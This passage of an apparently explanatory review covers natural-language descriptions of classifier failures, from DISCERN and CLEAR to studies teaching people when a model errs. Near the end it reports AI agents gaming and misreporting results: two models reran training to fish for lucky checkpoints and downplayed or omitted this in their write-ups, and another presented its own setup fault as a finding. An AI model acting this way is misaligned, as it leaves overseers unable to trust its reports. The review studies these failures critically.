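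Grouping mattered far more than the wording of the descriptions. When Menon and Srivastava clustered the TREC questions with an older model for turning text into numbers, accuracy after retraining was 68.2% with refined descriptions and 65.8% without any. With a newer model, it was 79.2% and 78.0%. Better grouping therefore added 11 to 12 points, while better descriptions added one to two. Johnson and colleagues found something similar with people, whose hypotheses about Domino's slices were right about twice as often as their hypotheses about random errors.

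### A stronger model and a weaker checker

Menon and Srivastava also had GPT-4 write the descriptions in place of GPT-3.5, again with 1,000 new examples:

| Descriptions | TREC, GPT-3.5 | TREC, GPT-4 | AG News, GPT-3.5 | AG News, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 78.98% | 81.12% | 80.96% | 86.44% |
| Refined | 79.21% | 79.62% | 83.44% | 86.85% |

On AG News, accuracy was 80.7% without descriptions and 86.4% with GPT-4's first descriptions. That gain is about twice the gain from GPT-3.5's refined descriptions, which makes it the study's best evidence that the quality of a description matters.

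Refinement, however, no longer helped much. It added only 0.4 points on AG News, and on TREC the classifier did better with GPT-4's first descriptions (81.12%) than with its refined ones (79.62%). The TREC difference may be due to chance, because results on that dataset varied by 1.5 to 2 points between runs with GPT-3.5. Or GPT-4 may have been revising good descriptions because Mixtral, a weaker model, sometimes misjudged which texts fit them.

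Strong models can still benefit from checking. In Zhong and colleagues' tests of D5, verification more than tripled GPT-4's success rate at recovering known differences. D5 generates many descriptions and keeps those that hold up against the data, whereas DISCERN rewrites a single description until it passes. Even a mediocre checker can remove a false description from a set of candidates, but rewriting a good description to satisfy such a checker can make it worse.

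### Recognising a kind of text on which a classifier fails

In DISCERN's user study, 24 workers recruited through Prolific learned about clusters of texts on which a classifier did badly. They saw either examples from a cluster or DISCERN's description of it, then judged whether each of six new texts belonged to that cluster. Some of the texts that didn't belong closely resembled those that did, so the workers couldn't rely on superficial similarity.

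Workers who read a description were right 79.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% for those who saw examples. They took about as long (177 seconds versus 185) and rated what they had seen as more helpful (3.83 versus 3.00). Menon and Srivastava report marginal statistical significance for the helpfulness rating but none for accuracy. The texts came from only one or two clusters per dataset.

The study compared the model's descriptions with raw examples, but not with descriptions written by people. An analyst who had read the same cluster might have written "stories about regulating the internet", and the workers might have done just as well with that. The result supports putting a pattern into words, but it provides little evidence about whether a model or a person should write the description.

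Recognising that a text belongs to a cluster is also different from predicting that the classifier will fail on it. In the TREC clusters that DISCERN repaired, the classifier got nearly everything wrong, so recognising the cluster was almost enough to predict failure. But in a cluster with an error rate of 30%, someone who recognised every text correctly and always predicted failure would be wrong seven times in ten.

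### Teaching people when to distrust a language model

Stringham and colleagues directly tested whether people could tell when GPT-3.5 would be wrong on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Twenty participants looked at 20 questions and, without having to answer them, decided for each whether they would use the AI, would not use it, or were uncertain. They then learned descriptions of GPT-3.5's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again in a new order.

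After learning the descriptions, 18 of the 20 participants predicted the model's failures more accurately. The improvement was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0009). Accuracy rose by an average of 20 percentage points for people without graduate training in computer science and 11 points for those with it. Some participants still did badly, with accuracy as low as 25%.

The study had no group that judged the questions twice without learning anything in between. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having thought about the questions before, or from hearing in general terms that GPT-3.5 makes mistakes. Teaching a second group descriptions of a different model's failures would have shown whether the content mattered.

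The results for individual subjects give some idea of what people learned:

| Subject | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Questions that fit no description | 0% | 63% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| Elementary maths | 60% | 92% |
| High-school computer science | 33% | 33% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
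| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Each participant judged only 20 questions spread over many subjects, so these figures are rough. Still, every subject in which people improved, except business ethics, is named in the descriptions they learned. A participant who had read that GPT-3.5 was weak at elementary maths only needed to recognise an elementary maths question.

In four subjects, people got worse, apparently because they applied descriptions to questions that didn't clearly fit them. Wu and colleagues' specialists similarly interpreted the same error category in very different ways. Developers should therefore test descriptions on the people who will use them. This takes little effort: before teaching a description to anyone, a developer can ask several people to mark which of 20 inputs fit it. If they disagree, the wording needs work even if the pattern is real.

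In a pilot with six crowdworkers, some gave nonsensical reasons for their choices and others assumed they could look things up. After rewriting the instructions, the researchers trusted only two of six responses. They recruited doctoral students in language technology and their friends instead, so the results may not hold for ordinary users.

### Knowing that the model is wrong without knowing the answer

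*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar et al., 2023) found no benefit from teaching people about GPT-3.5's failures on MMLU. Stringham and colleagues later reused its questions and its descriptions. The descriptions came from IntegrAI, a method that did poorly at recovering known failure patterns. The two studies reached opposite conclusions mainly because they measured different things.

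Mozannar and colleagues measured team accuracy, meaning how often people gave the right answer with the model's help. Suppose someone always used GPT-3.5 before the lesson, and afterwards answers the questions that fit a description without it. If n questions fit the description, then:

change in right answers = n × (person's accuracy − model's accuracy)

Both accuracies refer to the questions that fit the pattern. Under Stringham and colleagues' cut-off, a pattern is worth teaching if the model gets at least one in three of these questions wrong. At that rate, GPT-3.5 would answer 20 of 30 correctly. A person who knows only 12 of the answers would get eight fewer right by following the advice, despite having correctly learned where the model is unreliable.

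This probably explains why the same teaching did help in another of Mozannar and colleagues' tests, where people classified images aided by an object detector. Most people can check for themselves what a photograph shows, but few can answer exam questions on subjects they never studied.

Prediction is the better test of whether a description is clear and accurate, because team accuracy also depends on how much anatomy the user knows. Team accuracy matters more to a hospital or company deciding whether teaching is worth the time. A user who distrusts the model but can't answer alone needs another source of help, such as a colleague or a reference book, which neither study provided.

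### People guide, the model searches

DISCERN involves people only after the analysis is finished. In an older line of work, a person and a language model take turns. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, introduced AdaTest, which helps a developer look for failures that nobody has collected yet. The language model suggests test inputs, and the developer keeps the ones that expose real failures and sorts them into topics. The language model then suggests more inputs like the ones kept. After repairing the model under test, the developer repeats the search in case the repair has caused new failures.

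Ribeiro and Lundberg found that users were five to ten times as effective at finding failures with AdaTest as with existing methods. Menon and Srivastava cite the same work to warn that poorly chosen training examples can lower a classifier's overall accuracy, so they refine descriptions before using them.

Rastogi and colleagues (2023) extended the tool in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*. Their version, AdaTest++, gives people more ways to tell the language model what to test. Participants examined a commercial sentiment classifier and GPT-3 and found failures in 26 topics, some of which earlier audits had rarely reported.

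In AdaTest++, a person forms the hypothesis and the model supplies examples that confirm or refute it, which is close to the reverse of the division of work in DISCERN. The model's task is to extrapolate, and a wrong suggestion does very little harm because the developer can run it through the classifier and see at once whether the classifier fails on it. But AdaTest and AdaTest++ date from 2022 and 2023, so their results can't show whether a current model still needs the person's hypotheses.

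### A report for developers to explore

*CLEAR* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to do the first reading of a text-generating system's responses, such as answers to questions about documents, and gives the developer a report to explore. An LLM judge scores each response and writes a short critique. A language model then summarises the critiques of imperfect responses, turns them into a list of recurring issues, and matches each critique to the issues it mentions. The developer can see how common each issue is, filter by issue or score, and open the individual responses behind each count.

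The links to individual responses are useful because the list of issues can be vague. Here, slightly reworded, are the most common issues that CLEAR found when Mixtral answered technical support questions:

| Issue | Share of all responses |
|---|---|
| Leaves out details or steps that the user needs | 36.3% |
| Not specific or complete enough | 31.2% |
| Leaves out useful links or sources | 9.2% |
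| Contains wrong or off-topic statements | 8.6% |

The first two issues sound like the same complaint. CLEAR found problems in 48.1% of the responses, so at least 19.4% of all responses must have both issues (36.3 + 31.2 − 48.1). A developer would have to read some of these responses to learn which details were missing and whether users would have needed those details.

The list also depends on the judge's instructions. The judge missed some unsupported claims by the system when given a general prompt. It found more of them when given task-specific criteria, but missed that some answers ended abruptly. Someone who used only one set of instructions would have overlooked a real problem.

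CLEAR can run without correct answers to compare against, which saves work. But its counts may then include problems that don't exist, like those language models reported in Chirkova and colleagues' tests.

Twelve AI practitioners and researchers tried CLEAR on three datasets and filled in a questionnaire. Three-quarters of them normally inspect outputs by hand. On average, they rated the tool 4.25 both for saving time and for being better than their existing practice, but only 3.83 for trustworthiness. About three-quarters said they would act on its findings or consider doing so. Some found the issues it reported vague or couldn't tell which were most serious, and asked for severity ratings.

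These ratings measure how useful the tool seemed to people who had just tried it. Yehudai and colleagues, who developed CLEAR at IBM Research and the Hebrew University, did not test whether participants worked faster or found more real problems than they would have with a manual analysis. A fairer test would give two groups of developers the same system and the same number of hours, one group with CLEAR and the other with a spreadsheet, and compare how much each group improved the system on new inputs.

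### Who should read the failures first?

Husain and Shankar advise people to write their own notes before they look at a model's suggestions. CLEAR instead shows the developer a finished list of issues first. No published experiment seems to have compared the two orders, so the advice is based on experience and indirect evidence.

Some of that evidence favours reading failures first. A developer who has read none will find it hard to notice what is missing from a list, just as Csurka and colleagues' methods couldn't report darkness when no sentence on their list mentioned it. Reading other people's explanations may also narrow an analyst's ideas. The practitioners in Cabrera and colleagues' study, who had all read the same reports, mostly came up with the same few hypotheses.

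With slices, by contrast, people were more often right when an algorithm had sorted the errors for them. But Domino gives its users groups of photographs without names or explanations. A developer could have software sort the failures, look at examples from each group, and write down a hypothesis before reading the language model's. This would keep the benefit of good grouping without letting the model's wording influence the developer's first interpretation.

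It would also be wise to read a few failures in random order, in case the grouping has scattered an important kind of failure across several clusters. DISCERN would miss that kind of failure if it didn't raise any cluster's error rate above the average.

To test whether developers should read the errors before or after seeing a model's list, researchers could plant several known blind spots in a classifier and randomly assign developers to one order or the other. They could then count how many blind spots each group found, including those the model had missed. Asking developers which order they preferred wouldn't be enough, because they wouldn't know which blind spots they had missed.

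### What current models still do badly

DISCERN and both teaching studies used models that are now several generations old. Current models are much more capable, but recent tests by Epoch AI, a research group, show that they still make serious mistakes when they interpret results. These tests cover research work in general, not descriptions of classifier errors.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave models tasks from Epoch's daily work and graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to employees. One task was to run a pilot experiment on other language models. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

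Astra's error analysis failed because it treated a fault in its own setup as a weakness of the models under test. GPT-4o made a similar mistake in Chirkova and colleagues' study, where it criticised the content of an answer that the system had cut off at its length limit. A person who opened a few of Astra's failed runs would probably have seen that the answers were missing and asked why. Raising the limit and rerunning the experiment would have shown whether the limit was the cause.

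Hong and colleagues found that the models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones, including picking up patterns from examples. Finding the pattern in a set of mistakes looks more like an open-ended task, while testing a hypothesis that someone has already written down looks more like a clearly defined one.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which covers a later round of these tests with newer models, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's own index of model capabilities.

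A model may also be a poor judge of its own descriptions. Menon and Srivastava had one model check another's descriptions partly to avoid confirmation bias, and they cite evidence that language models favour their own output. A model that writes a failure report should therefore not also judge whether a person's report is better.

Letting a model judge its own repairs is risky too. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better way of training language models. When they made little progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs, which could make a useless method look better by luck. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left its reruns out of its write-up entirely.

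Several of DISCERN's gains were smaller than the variation between runs. An agent that describes a classifier's errors, writes new examples and retrains the classifier could therefore obtain a similar apparent gain by retraining five times and reporting the best result. To prevent this, a developer can fix the number of runs in advance and measure the final accuracy on texts the agent has never seen.
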